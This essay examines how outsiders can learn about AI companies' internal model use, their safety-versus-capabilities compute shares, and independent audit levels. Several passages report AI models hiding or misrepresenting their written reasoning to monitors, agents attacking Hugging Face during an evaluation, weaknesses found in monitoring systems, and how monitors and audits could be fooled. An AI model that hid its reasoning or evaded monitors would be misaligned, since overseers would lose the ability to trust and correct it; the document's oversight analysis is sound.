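Charnock and colleagues have the better definition for judging safety conduct, because a model that can sabotage training code is dangerous whether or not customers can buy it. They accept that models that only the company can use pose an extra problem, since outsiders can't measure their abilities or judge how much harm a thief could do with them. They would call these "unreleased models" and study them separately. The two groups' concerns are more alike than their definitions, because Stix and colleagues also treat the use of AI for high-value work, such as AI research,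 as a central feature of internal deployment. Under a reporting rule, companies could state which models do privileged work and which of those the public can't test.

### Signs that reach outsiders

Companies sometimes mention earlier internal use in the documents they publish with a model. Charnock and colleagues cite Anthropic's statement that its staff widely used Mythos Preview during the later stages of its development, and OpenAI's statement that its researchers used Codex, its coding agent, to monitor and debug the training of new Codex models. Such statements are believable, but they come late, and "widely used" could describe half the staff or nearly all of them. If a company never releases a model, it may never publish such a document.

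Outsiders can occasionally estimate how long a company used a model before outsiders learned of it. Hashim's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* quotes the policy specialist Dave Kasten, who pointed out that Anthropic's staff had Mythos about a month before the US government knew of it. Kasten was commenting on a new executive order with a 30-day review period for AI models. He thought the period was a reasonable compromise, but that the bigger question was how much the government can see of companies' internal use.

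A long gap between a model's first internal use and its release may mean that the company tested the model carefully, or that it kept its best model for its own use. Outsiders can measure the gap only for models they eventually hear about. Suppose a company releases three models after using them internally for one, two and three months, and has used a fourth for a year without announcing it. Outsiders would calculate an average gap of two months, but the true average is 4.5 months and still growing.

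Staff sometimes reveal what unreleased models can do by sharing the models' results. An Anthropic mathematician proved the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old, with an unreleased research version of Claude, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped solve hundreds of other mathematical problems. Anyone with the training can check a proof, so these results are strong evidence that the companies have very capable internal models. They don't show whether the same models edit training code, or who supervises them if they do.

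Companies can also report what their staff think of a model, as Anthropic did with its survey of 16 employees. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) recommended a larger sample, different framing and finer answer options. With those changes, staff surveys could give outsiders useful evidence of how much of the company's research its models can do.

In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, an Axios article published on November 24, Mills (2026) cites more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. They said that Anthropic and OpenAI both had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed these models could be released safely. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted companies to stop training new models. The sources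 also said that the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them.

Two dozen sources are a lot for one article, but they are a small fraction of the people who work at the two companies. Much of what they told Mills was opinion, and a reader can't check "far more powerful" without a model name, a test score or a date.

The companies' replies, as Mills reports them, make the account more credible because neither company denied having such models. An Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. OpenAI cited new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

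The account is harder to reconcile with Anthropic's August risk report, which described an unreleased model called Model 2. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, quotes the company's description of the model as "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5", with a smaller jump in ability than the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. Anthropic may have trained a much stronger model by November, or Mills's sources may have been thinking mainly of OpenAI or exaggerating, but the public record doesn't show which.

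Mills also reports a debate over whether to stop releasing frontier models and use them only inside the companies. If the companies did that, outsiders would lose most of the evidence that comes with a release. They would depend on leaks, results the companies chose to show, and reports not tied to a launch.

### What companies told the Future of Life Institute

For its 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute asked companies three questions about "broad" internal deployment, meaning that many teams in the company can use a model for normal work. The table gives the answers the Institute published, with gaps in the first column filled from its grading notes.

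| Company | When did outside safety tests take place? | What testing does broad internal use require? | Which safeguards does it require? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | After broad internal use began | "Other": describes growing concern about models with strong hacking ability, and its monitoring of coding agents | Refers to its previous answer |
| Anthropic | Not specified | No published answer | A "nuanced rigorous approach" that varies with the product, the type of harm and the use |
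| Google DeepMind | Not specified | No published answer | No published answer |
| Meta | Before broad internal use began | No published answer | No published answer |
| Z.ai | It commissioned none | Formal risk management, less strict than for release | Misuse protections, logs kept for at least 30 days, analysis of all interactions, live monitoring |
| xAI, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral | Didn't answer the survey | Didn't answer | Didn't answer |

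OpenAI's answer about timing is believable because it is unflattering. Outside testers can help protect the public if they finish before a release, but by then OpenAI's own systems have already been exposed to whatever problems the testers find. OpenAI gave the Future of Life Institute (2025) the same answer the previous year. The Institute now recommends that OpenAI evaluate the risks of internal use before that use begins. Meta already does better on this point, if its answer is accurate.

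OpenAI's answer about requirements changed between 2025 and 2026. In 2025 it wrote that models at its Critical level would need extra safeguards during development, and that it had no models at that level. In 2026 it wrote that internal use becomes a concern when a model reaches the High level for hacking ability, one level below Critical. OpenAI's framework had already required safeguards for large-scale internal use at the High level in April 2025, but OpenAI left this out of its 2025 answer, so the change may not reflect new caution.

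OpenAI also described its monitoring in more detail than any other company. A powerful model reads the full record of what internal coding agents do, including their reasoning, and alerts staff to actions that break the rules or go against what the user wanted. OpenAI wrote that the system covers all "standard" internal coding agents. That may not include agents taking part in an evaluation, such as those that attacked Hugging Face a few weeks after the index's cutoff date. A monitor that relies on a model's written reasoning will also be less useful if Mills's sources are right that some models write misleading versions of it.

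Z.ai listed more safeguards than any other company, but the survey let companies select them from a menu, which takes little effort, and the Institute found no public plan from Z.ai for monitoring internal use. Anthropic's answer is too vague to compare with Z.ai's, and it repeated almost word for word what the company wrote in 2025. Ranking Z.ai first because it listed the most safeguards would be a mistake without evidence that they exist and work.

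Public documents fill some of the gaps in the survey. Meta promises in its safety framework to report the risks of internal use to the authorities, with faster updates if a model's abilities jump unexpectedly. Google DeepMind says it will consider the risks of internal use once a model becomes good enough at stealth, and will add safeguards such as monitoring the model's reasoning if the risk is unacceptable. xAI says it intends to publish information about its internal use of AI, but the Institute found no public monitoring plan from xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba or Mistral.

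Another survey question was whether companies must tell anyone outside the company when tests show that a model is too dangerous to deploy, even if they never release it. OpenAI said it had no written policy requiring this. Google DeepMind said it aims to inform governments in some cases. Outsiders learned about Astra before its release because OpenAI chose to tell them, and it might not do so next time.

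### What companies could disclose

Charnock and colleagues propose 15 questions for companies to answer about the models they use for privileged tasks. They sort the questions into four groups and, for each, consider what could go wrong if a company answered.

| Group | What the company would disclose | Main risks | How to reduce them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models relate to public ones and how far they exceed them; scores on tests of AI research skills; the share of internal model use that goes to them | Rivals learn the company's strategy and speed up their own research; testing takes effort | Publish after a short delay or in broad terms; give exact figures to regulators; retest after major updates or every 90 days |
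| Usage | The tasks; how long models work without human direction; the share of changes to training systems that a human expert reviews | Rivals copy the company's methods; the public or regulators object to weak supervision | Publish a summary; give details to trusted assessors |
| Safeguards | Monitoring and other controls; attempts to defeat them; results of tests for misalignment | Attackers, or the models themselves, learn how to get around the controls | Publish how the company trains models to behave; keep details of specific defenses confidential |
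| Governance | Prohibited uses; rules and reporting channels for staff; how the company responds to bad behavior; how it reviews its practices; who has access | Embarrassment; managers avoid looking for problems they would have to report | Publish a summary; let assessors keep some reviews confidential |

These remedies work well for technical secrets, since a company can say that it monitors all its coding agents without explaining how to fool the monitor. They are less effective at protecting the company from embarrassment. Charnock and colleagues admit that keeping a report confidential can't stop a regulator from finding the company's practices inadequate. For everyone except the company, that possibility is a reason to favor disclosure.

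They also warn that a company could use its rivals' disclosures to argue that its own rules are good enough because a competitor's are weaker. This is a real danger, since some companies' frameworks already let them relax safeguards in response to competitors. But the same disclosures would let critics point to the competitor with the strongest rules.

Companies could answer these questions in system cards or in separate reports. Charnock and colleagues prefer separate reports, published every 90 days or sooner if internal use changes significantly. Model 2 shows why separate reports are better. Anthropic had no plan to release the model, so outsiders would probably not have read about it in a system card. They learned of it from one of Anthropic's regular risk reports, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026).

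Stix and colleagues propose that companies write a system card before internal use begins and share it with selected staff and government agencies. They also propose a team to manage internal use and a separate board to oversee it. Some companies have taken steps in this direction. Before Anthropic gave its staff wide access to Mythos Preview, it set aside 24 hours to test whether the model would misbehave. That is much better than no check, but it is short for a model that may then help build its successors. OpenAI now treats internal deployment as a separate stage between research and release, with its own alignment tests and monitoring.

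Charnock and colleagues considered asking how many models a company was using internally and how long it had used each one, but gave these questions lower priority. The second question seems to deserve higher priority. Rivals would learn little from the date on which a company first gave a model to many of its staff if the company disclosed it a few months later. If outsiders had this date for every model, including those never released, they could measure the gap, which they now have to guess.

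The proposal's biggest weakness is that outsiders would have trouble checking the answers. Charnock and colleagues think companies have little incentive to mislead, because a false statement stays on record and could be exposed later. That is too optimistic for facts that leave no evidence outside the company. They also want stronger outside oversight, and cite METR's work inside four companies as an example.

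### What outsiders know about Anthropic

Anthropic is a good test of the list because it has published a lot about its internal models. The table applies the 15 questions to its publications up to the August 2026 risk report, and to what others have reported about them. The marks are rough, since that report is 186 pages long and a detail in it could change an "unknown" to "partly known".

| Question | Status | Evidence |
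|---|---|---|
| How do internal models relate to public ones? | Partly known | Model 2 is an exploratory version; its exact relation to Mythos 5 is unclear |
| How do they score on tests of AI research skills? | Partly known | Anthropic has published scores for released models, and test results for Mythos before its release |
| What share of internal model use goes to them? | Unknown | Staff use Mythos 5 and Model 2 "heavily" |
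| How far do they exceed public models? | Known | Model 2 is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 |
| What tasks do they do? | Known | Research, coding and other work as agents |
| How long do they work without human direction? | Unknown | No typical figure |
| What share of changes to training systems does an expert review? | Unknown | Claude writes most new production code, but that isn't a review rate |
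| What safeguards apply? | Known | Monitoring of coding sessions, proposed code changes and security |
| Has anyone tried to defeat them? | Partly known | A METR employee found several weaknesses in part of the system |
| How do the models do on tests for misalignment? | Partly known | Anthropic raised its overall estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" |
| Which uses are prohibited? | Unknown | Anthropic recommends stricter limits for the whole industry but doesn't promise to adopt them alone |
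| What rules and reporting channels do staff have? | Partly known | One whistleblowing policy is public; the broader one isn't |
| Which behaviors does it monitor, and how does it respond? | Partly known | It plans to search its logs for security threats and worrying behavior by staff or models |
| How does it review its practices? | Known | Regular risk reports, some with outside review |
| Who has access? | Partly known | Anthropic doesn't expect wide use of another internal model, Model 1, even among staff |

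Outsiders can answer four of the questions clearly and seven partly, and they know almost nothing about four others. They know more about what Anthropic's models can do and how the company monitors them than about how much freedom the models have. In its February report, Anthropic described several kinds of monitoring but redacted one appendix completely.

Charnock and colleagues identified four questions as especially useful and easy to answer. Anthropic has broadly answered two of them, on how far its internal models exceed public ones and on safeguards, and has partly answered the one about monitoring and responding to bad behavior. The fourth asks what share of changes to its training systems a human expert reviews. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Claude writes a "large majority" of the code that goes into Anthropic's production systems, but that doesn't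 show how much of the code experts review. If they review very little, one model could introduce a flaw that reaches the next without a person seeing it.

The August report also shows how much outsiders miss between reports. Mowshowitz lists several lapses that Anthropic disclosed in it, including two that no outsider could have found by testing a public model. In one, agents with access to sensitive resources ran without monitoring or restrictions. In the other, training put pressure on the reasoning that models write out, which can teach them to write what a grader wants to see.

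## Whether the compute split between safety and capabilities can be known

A company's computing power should be easier to account for than its supervision of AI agents, because companies have to track chips that cost them billions of dollars. A frontier developer could in principle add up the chip hours it used for safety research and publish them as a share of its total.

Three published figures look like safety's share of compute, but they are shares of different things. OpenAI promised 20% in 2023, Anthropic measured 6% in July 2026, and OpenAI reported 20% in August 2026.

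### OpenAI's promise of 20%

In July 2023 OpenAI announced its Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. It promised to devote "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to that problem.

The words "to date" fixed the amount in July 2023, so the promise didn't grow when OpenAI bought or rented more chips, though many people took it to mean a fifth of all the compute the company would have. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, an analysis by Josh You for the research group Epoch AI, found that OpenAI's spending on compute has been growing about threefold a year. If the company's compute has grown at that pace since the announcement, a fifth of what it had in July 2023 was only about 0.7% of what it had three years later. The word "secured" is also unclear,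 since it could include chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received.

The schedule was no clearer. The Fortune article *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) quoted a source who said that OpenAI never told the team how it would calculate the 20%. The source listed three possibilities, which the table applies to a hypothetical stock of 10,000 chips.

| Schedule | Chips in the first year | Chips in the fourth year | Total over four years |
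|---|---|---|---|
| 20% every year | 2,000 | 2,000 | 8,000 chip-years |
| 5% every year | 500 | 500 | 2,000 chip-years |
| 1% or 2% for three years, then the rest | 100 | 1,500 | 2,000 chip-years |

Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded their team of about 25 people and moved the remaining members to other work. Six people familiar with the team told Kahn that it had never received close to 20%. OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter, and researchers could request extra "flex" compute in between. The six people said managers routinely turned down the team's requests. Bob McGrew, then OpenAI's vice president of research, relayed the refusals, and Mira Murati was among those who made the decisions.

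The six sources spoke anonymously, but Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute", which supports their account of a shortage, though not any particular number. Most of them said the shortage got worse after Sutskever voted to fire Sam Altman in November 2023, which would mean the team lost its compute when Sutskever, its leader, lost influence. One said the shortage had been there from the start, in which case OpenAI may never have set the compute aside.

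In April 2026 the New Yorker put the team's actual share at 1 to 2%. That is far below 20%, but the team would have received the same share in its early years under the third schedule. Even an exact figure for 2023 and 2024 therefore can't prove that OpenAI broke the literal terms of its promise, because the four years don't end until July 2027. The refused requests and the team's closure are better evidence against the company, because if it had been saving most of the compute for the fourth year, it would presumably have told the team.

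In the summer of 2024, OpenAI wrote to a group of US senators that it had promised at least 20% of the compute it had secured to AI safety "over a multi-year period". It said it had always meant this compute for safety work across the company, not for one team, and that it was still keeping the promise.

The 2023 announcement partly supports this. It called the Superalignment team OpenAI's "chief basic research bet" and said the company expected many teams to contribute. But it promised the compute for aligning superintelligence, and "AI safety" is much broader. It could include a filter that stops ChatGPT from giving dangerous advice. "Multi-year" is also looser than four years. Both changes make the promise easier to keep, and OpenAI gave the senators no running total that anyone could use to check its progress.

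Keeping the promise would also now take little of OpenAI's compute. On the same assumption about growth, the company could have supplied the whole amount with less than three days of its total mid-2026 compute under the second or third schedule, or about 11 days under the first. OpenAI may well be able to say truthfully in July 2027 that it kept its word, but this would reveal almost nothing about its priorities in the years since it made the promise.

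### Anthropic's measurement of 6%

On September 17, 2026, days after Dario Amodei called for a coordinated slowdown, Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. It gave figures on the share of the company's AI research and development (R&D) that AI does itself, how well Anthropic oversees its agents, and how it divides its compute. Anthropic included compute partly because it is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*).

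Anthropic examined its compute use from July 13 to 20. Safety research used about 6% of the compute that went to AI R&D, and AI-driven research used about 12%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*.

*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, instead reports the second figure as safety's share of the compute within AI-driven research. That would mean AI agents spent twice as large a share of their compute on safety as Anthropic's research did overall. On EconoTimes' reading, agents used 12% of the research compute, and the figure doesn't show what they used it for. EconoTimes is more likely to be right, because Anthropic also discussed limiting the share of compute available to AI research agents, and a company that wanted such a limit would need to know their current share.

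Anthropic regards 6% as a conservative estimate because it excluded work that improves both safety and capabilities, as well as the compute for its safety classifiers, the programs that check for misuse. IT之家 reports that Anthropic also warned that the percentage doesn't represent its whole effort on safety, since safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model.

These choices lower the figure, but dividing by R&D compute instead of total compute raises it. If half of Anthropic's compute went to R&D, safety research would have taken about 3% of the total.

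A single week may also be unrepresentative. Suppose a company's safety researchers use 60 units of compute every week. Their share is 6% in a week when a large training run brings R&D compute to 1,000 units, but 10% in a week without the run, when R&D uses 600. Anthropic hasn't shown whether the week in July was typical.

Anthropic describes the measurements as prototypes and says that comparing companies would require common methods and independent verification. It plans to have embedded evaluators monitor the figures. METR's first published assessment under its new access to Anthropic was about the pace of research, so no outsider appears to have verified the 6% figure yet. Still, Anthropic gave a number, a period and a rule for what it counted, which is more than OpenAI has given for its promise. Anthropic is also unlikely to have inflated the figure to look good, since 6% is low.

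Anthropic's measurement of automation shows how much the choice of unit matters. The company drew about 15,000 research tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into a tree of categories. The tree had 542 categories, including 378 at the most detailed level. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model graded how much of it AI did, on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Claude led about 26% of the research work in August, up from less than 1% in February. It at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work and did none of it entirely alone.

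If EconoTimes is right, AI led about a quarter of the work but used only about an eighth of the compute. The two figures come from different months, and having Claude grade Claude's contribution is an obvious weakness. But the shares need not match, because a person can direct a training run that uses more chips than thousands of smaller tasks combined. Similarly, safety could be much more than 6% of Anthropic's research if measured by tasks or people.

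### OpenAI's other 20%

OpenAI described a new monitoring system in August 2026, when it announced its two-week pause in reinforcement learning. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, the system reads the reasoning a model writes before acting, while classifiers monitor the model's internal state. The system sends anything suspicious to an automated investigator, which can alert staff. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes, and a run stops if staff can't clear the alert in that time.

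OpenAI put the compute needed for these checks at "roughly 20 percent of the inference compute being monitored". *Inference* means running a trained model. The checks need about 20 chip-hours for every 100 that the monitored models use.

This figure is unrelated to the one in the 2023 promise, though it could easily be mistaken for the promise's fulfillment. The monitoring covers all training and testing in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools, and all inference with Astra. OpenAI didn't say what share of its total compute that is. If it were 10%, monitoring would add 2% to the company's compute use, and if it were 40%, monitoring would add 8%.

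A company that runs twice as many powerful agents needs about twice as much compute to monitor them. If it counted monitoring as safety work, it could report a big increase in safety compute because it had taken on more risk.

The figure is more useful as evidence of what one precaution costs. OpenAI accepted a substantial expense on its most sensitive work and told The Register that customers wouldn't pay for it. A careless company would be reluctant to do the same. But outsiders can't confirm that the monitors run on everything OpenAI says they cover.

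### What outsiders can estimate for themselves

Outsiders can estimate reasonably well how much compute a company has without its help. According to Josh You, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

OpenAI has disclosed how much power its computing capacity draws, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* explains how to estimate the company's chips from those figures. OpenAI mostly uses Nvidia chips and reportedly rents them on long contracts, so the mix of chips it adds each year probably resembles the mix Nvidia sold that year, after some delay for delivery. Epoch divides the added power among Nvidia's chip models in proportion to their sales, then calculates the computing capacity from each model's specifications.

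Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* uses this method to estimate that OpenAI was using 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, up from a smaller share a year earlier. The estimates for Anthropic are less certain. Compute use is harder still to estimate for Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory, because their parent companies own enormous stocks of chips but give them only part of the capacity, as Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* notes.

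Outsiders can sometimes separate R&D compute from other compute. Epoch AI's *Company spending breakdown* does this for Anthropic, MiniMax and Z.ai, using The Information's reporting for the Anthropic figures. Investors care about this division because serving customers brings in revenue now and research may bring it in later, so the press tends to report the figures.

The breakdown doesn't show how much compute goes to safety. Its categories are R&D compute, other compute, staff and everything else, and for Anthropic it can't separate out even staff costs. Safety researchers use the same kinds of chips as their colleagues, often in the same rented data centers. If a company canceled all its safety experiments and gave the chips to a team training a coding model, its power use and cloud bill might not change.

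Safety's share is also too small to find by subtraction. If half of Anthropic's $10 billion in the quarter went to R&D, and 6% of that half went to safety research, then safety research would have cost about $300 million. A 10% error in the estimated total would be $1 billion, more than three times as much.

Some outsiders have tried counting publications. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* collected the titles and dates of companies' research, used a Gemini model to classify each work as safety or not from its title, and estimated how the safety share changed over time at each company. It cautions against comparing Google DeepMind with OpenAI and Anthropic because the titles came from different kinds of sources, an index of papers in one case and the front page of a company's website in the other.

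Publications are an even poorer guide to how companies divide their compute. Some safety papers require very little of it. Companies also have good commercial reasons to publish their safety research and keep their best training methods secret, so safety probably makes up a larger share of their published research than of all their research.

### How one company could truthfully report three shares

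Even full access to a company's records wouldn't produce one correct answer. The table divides 1,000 units of compute at an invented company.

| Use | Units |
|---|---|
| Serving customers | 450 |
| Classifiers that check customers' requests for misuse | 50 |
| Research only on safety | 20 |
| Research that serves both safety and capabilities | 80 |
| Monitoring of the company's own agents | 25 |
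| Other R&D, nearly all on capabilities | 375 |

The last four rows add up to 500 units of R&D. The company could describe its safety work in at least three ways without saying anything false.

| What it counts as safety | What it divides by | Safety share |
|---|---|---|
| Research only on safety (20) | All compute (1,000) | 2% |
| Research only on safety (20) | R&D compute (500) | 4% |
| That research, work that serves both ends, and monitoring of its own agents (125) | R&D compute (500) | 25% |

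A company that wanted to look careful would choose the 25% figure, though its critics could quote 2% just as truthfully. If the company had published 4% the year before, it could announce a sixfold increase without having run any extra experiments.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a standard format in which companies would report their compute and outside auditors would check it. The format lists idle chips separately, since new racks and spares are part of a company's stock but do no work. It also separates customer use that feeds back into training, because when a company trains its next model on conversations with users, some of the compute that served those users has contributed to capabilities as well.

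In Dean and Larsen's illustrative disclosure, R&D without significant effects on capabilities takes 4% of all compute, and capabilities research takes 64%. As a share of R&D compute alone, the 4% would be about 6%, which matches Anthropic's figure by coincidence.

To interpret a company's figure for the share of compute used for safety, readers need to know what total the company divided by and how it classified monitoring and work that serves both safety and capabilities. Readers can calculate whichever share they want if the company reports the amount of compute in each category, but a percentage alone limits them to the share the company chose.

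### Research that serves both ends

Most of the uncertainty in the example comes from the 80 units of mixed research. Counting them as safety instead of capabilities raises safety's share of R&D from 4% to 20%.

A lot of real work serves both safety and capabilities. A model that follows instructions more precisely is less likely to do something its users didn't want, and customers will also pay more for it. Tests of whether a model can hack into computers help a company decide on safeguards, and its engineers can also use them to find where the model is weak. The Superalignment team's best-known experiment, published in December 2023, used a weaker model to supervise a stronger one. If a similar method worked on superhuman AI, it would make that AI safer and help companies get more useful work out of it.

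Asking researchers about their intentions wouldn't solve this, since a person trying to make a model safe can still make it more capable. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) think the boundary is too fuzzy for any classification to track which activities improve capabilities. They propose a lopsided rule that treats missing capabilities work as much worse than labeling harmless work as capabilities. Dean and Larsen likewise count anything that improves capabilities as capabilities, even if it also helps safety.

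The rule supports a proposal to slow AI development by limiting the compute that companies spend on capabilities. Without the rule, a company could avoid the limit by renaming its projects. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, supports regular disclosures for the same reason.

The same rule has a drawback for judging how careful a company is, because it gives no credit for mixed research, however much risk that research removes. If regulators or graders rewarded a high safety share under this rule, a company would do better to fund a project with no commercial use than one that made its products both safer and more useful, even though the second project might well be the better use of the chips.

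The opposite rule, counting all mixed work as safety, is worse because a company could present almost any improvement to a model as a safety measure by arguing that more capable models make fewer mistakes. Splitting mixed work in half would give the invented company a safety share of 12%, which has no better basis than 4% or 20%.

Publishing examples would help more than refining the rule. Dean and Larsen suggest that each disclosure describe about 30 projects that the company classed as non-capabilities work, chosen at random but weighted toward those that used the most compute. A reader who found a project to speed up training among them would know to distrust the total. Companies would have to word the descriptions carefully to protect their secrets, and vague ones would be of little use, but readers could at least see what the company counts as non-capabilities work.

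### Why the share is a poor measure of quality

Even if outsiders agreed on a definition and a company reported its share honestly, they wouldn't know whether its safety research was any good. A team can use a million chip-hours on a badly designed experiment, or find a serious flaw in a monitor by thinking about it for a week.

The share can fall even when safety research grows. If the invented company doubled its pure safety research from 20 units to 40 while its R&D tripled from 500 to 1,500, the share would fall from 4% to 2.7%, though the added safety research might still not be enough to keep up with its models. If it instead moved 250 units from capabilities research to serving customers, safety's share of R&D would rise from 4% to 8% with no new safety research. Slowing its capabilities research might still make the company safer, but a reader would be wrong to credit its safety team.

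If half of Anthropic's compute went to R&D, the company would have spent about $300 million on safety research in one quarter of 2026, more than two thirds of what it spent on all its compute in 2023. That is a lot compared with the research that was possible three years earlier, but it may be little compared with what is needed to control the current models.

Safety work can also be limited by staff time rather than compute. Anthropic's September figures on oversight cover two systems. The first checks its agents' actions before they happen. In August it examined more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000. The second reviews completed work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, of which about 50 reach a human reviewer, according to IT之家. More chips would let Anthropic flag more transcripts or examine them more thoroughly, but they wouldn't give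 its staff more time to read. The figures also don't show how many dangerous actions both systems missed.

Compute still matters for safety work. One of Kahn's sources said the shortage had held back the Superalignment team's more ambitious ideas. Testing a model properly, with many attempts at each dangerous task, can also take a lot of compute. A safety team with almost none can't do this kind of work, however talented its members are.

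Outsiders most need to know whether safety researchers can get the compute they ask for. The number and size of the requests that managers refuse would show a shortage more directly than any percentage, and nobody would have to settle what counts as R&D. Researchers who expect a refusal may stop asking, however, so these figures could understate the shortage. The refusals at OpenAI were more revealing than its 20% pledge, but outsiders learned of them only because former and current insiders talked to a reporter.

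## What verification would require if a company might mislead its checkers

An auditor with access to OpenAI's records could have counted the compute requests that managers refused, provided the records were complete. Outside assessors have so far relied heavily on companies to be honest about what they disclose. For example, METR learned from Anthropic that one of the 16 employees in Anthropic's survey had never directly answered the question.

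Finding an honest company's mistakes is much easier than catching deliberate deception. Suppose a company ran 1,000 safety tests and carelessly misreported 50 of them. An auditor who reruns 60 randomly chosen tests has about a 95% chance of picking at least one of the 50. If the company instead deliberately left 50 embarrassing tests off the list it gave the auditor, the auditor could rerun every test on the list and find nothing wrong. To discover the missing tests, the auditor needs evidence that the company didn't prepare, such as a cloud provider's bill, a power meter or an employee's account.

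The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) describes verification as the ability to attest to another party's actions, for example whether a company ran particular safety tests or how much compute it has. It adds that verification shouldn't compromise a system's security or reveal proprietary information. That condition is hard to meet because the evidence that would expose a deception is often information an honest company has good reason to protect.

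### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues want independent auditors to check frontier developers regularly, much as accountants check company finances. They argue that publishing more documents would not be enough, since many safety details should stay confidential and take an expert to interpret. The audits would cover the whole company, because a model can cause harm even if it is never sold. Some of the paper's many co-authors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which might be hired for some of these audits.

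The paper defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which tell readers how much confidence an audit deserves. The costs are very rough guesses.

| Level | Length and cost | What auditors can see | What auditors do | What auditors take on trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Several versions of one system, with safety filters on or off; a few internal documents | Test for dangerous abilities; read the documents; interview key staff | Nearly everything the company says about itself |
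| AAL-2 (moderate) | Months; $1 million or more | Parts of the models' inner workings; samples of training and test logs; compute records; past incidents; staff in several departments | Rerun some of the company's tests; compare release decisions with policy; confirm that the model they tested is the one in use | That the samples are typical and the company isn't actively deceiving them |
| AAL-3 (high) | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models and training data; internal messages about safety; any system or decision | Monitor training and compute continuously; review major decisions as managers make them | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
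| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous; several million dollars a year | All of the above, plus the chips, the buildings and logs that reveal tampering | Inspect sites without warning; take sample chips apart; offer rewards for reports of hidden compute; attack their own checks | That nobody has found a completely new way to cheat or broken well-studied cryptography |

Audits at the two lower levels can find errors, but they are less likely to find fraud. In an AAL-1 audit, auditors might report that they found no evidence in three weeks that a system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. An AAL-2 audit could also catch a company that published only its most favorable test results, if the unfavorable ones were in the logs that auditors sampled. Neither audit would reliably reveal a training run that the company kept out of its records.

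Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for all frontier developers and AAL-2 for the leading ones. They expected AAL-2 to be achievable by mid-2026. METR's 11 weeks at Anthropic last autumn resembled an AAL-2 audit in length and in the use of staff interviews, but METR studied the pace of research, and an AAL-2 audit would also check the company's safety practices.

"Frontier AI Auditing" describes AAL-3 as very difficult at present and AAL-4 as infeasible, partly because the technical tools they require are immature or don't exist. To rule out a secret training run, AAL-3 auditors need a reliable account of all the company's compute, supported by cryptographic evidence that a particular model came from a particular training run. AAL-4 auditors also need proof from the hardware itself, in case the company has tampered with its monitoring software.

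The other obstacles are organizational. At AAL-3, auditors can investigate anything, someone other than the company pays them, and an oversight body inspects their work. AAL-4 calls for several audit teams that don't depend on one another, and probably for government involvement. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues guessed that if large investments began soon, AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027. Those dates now look optimistic, given the state of the hardware tools.

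Even a lower-level audit can make a company's refusal to disclose something more informative. If a company refuses to show auditors something without giving a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want the auditors to assume the worst, as financial auditors may. This inference is safer than one a reader draws from a gap in a system card, because the auditor has asked for a specific record and heard the company's reason for refusing.

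### How an audit of compute would work

Dean and Larsen designed their compute audit to verify a slowdown in AI development, so it has to work on companies with a lot to gain by cheating.

The company would first log every job that runs on its chips. Each entry would list the type of chip, the hours used and who started the job. Entries for research would also identify the code, the data and any other jobs or AI agents that the job launched, so an auditor could trace what a supposed safety experiment led to. Entries for customer use would record whether the company later trained on the conversations, and entries for monitoring would identify the work being checked.

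Next, the company would convert different chips into a common unit, such as the equivalent of one Nvidia H100. Suppose a company spends 1,000 hours on old chips for safety research and 1,000 hours on new chips, each two and a half times as powerful, for capabilities research. Safety research's share is 50% when measured in hours but 29% when measured in computing power. Without this conversion, a company could raise its reported safety share by giving its safety researchers the oldest chips.

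The company would then use AI and human reviewers to sort the jobs into capabilities work and everything else, and estimate how much compute was idle. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) also treats the choice of which activities to count as a central problem. It looks for rules that are hard to game but don't discourage responsible risk management. If safety tests counted toward a limit on compute, for instance, a company might run fewer of them.

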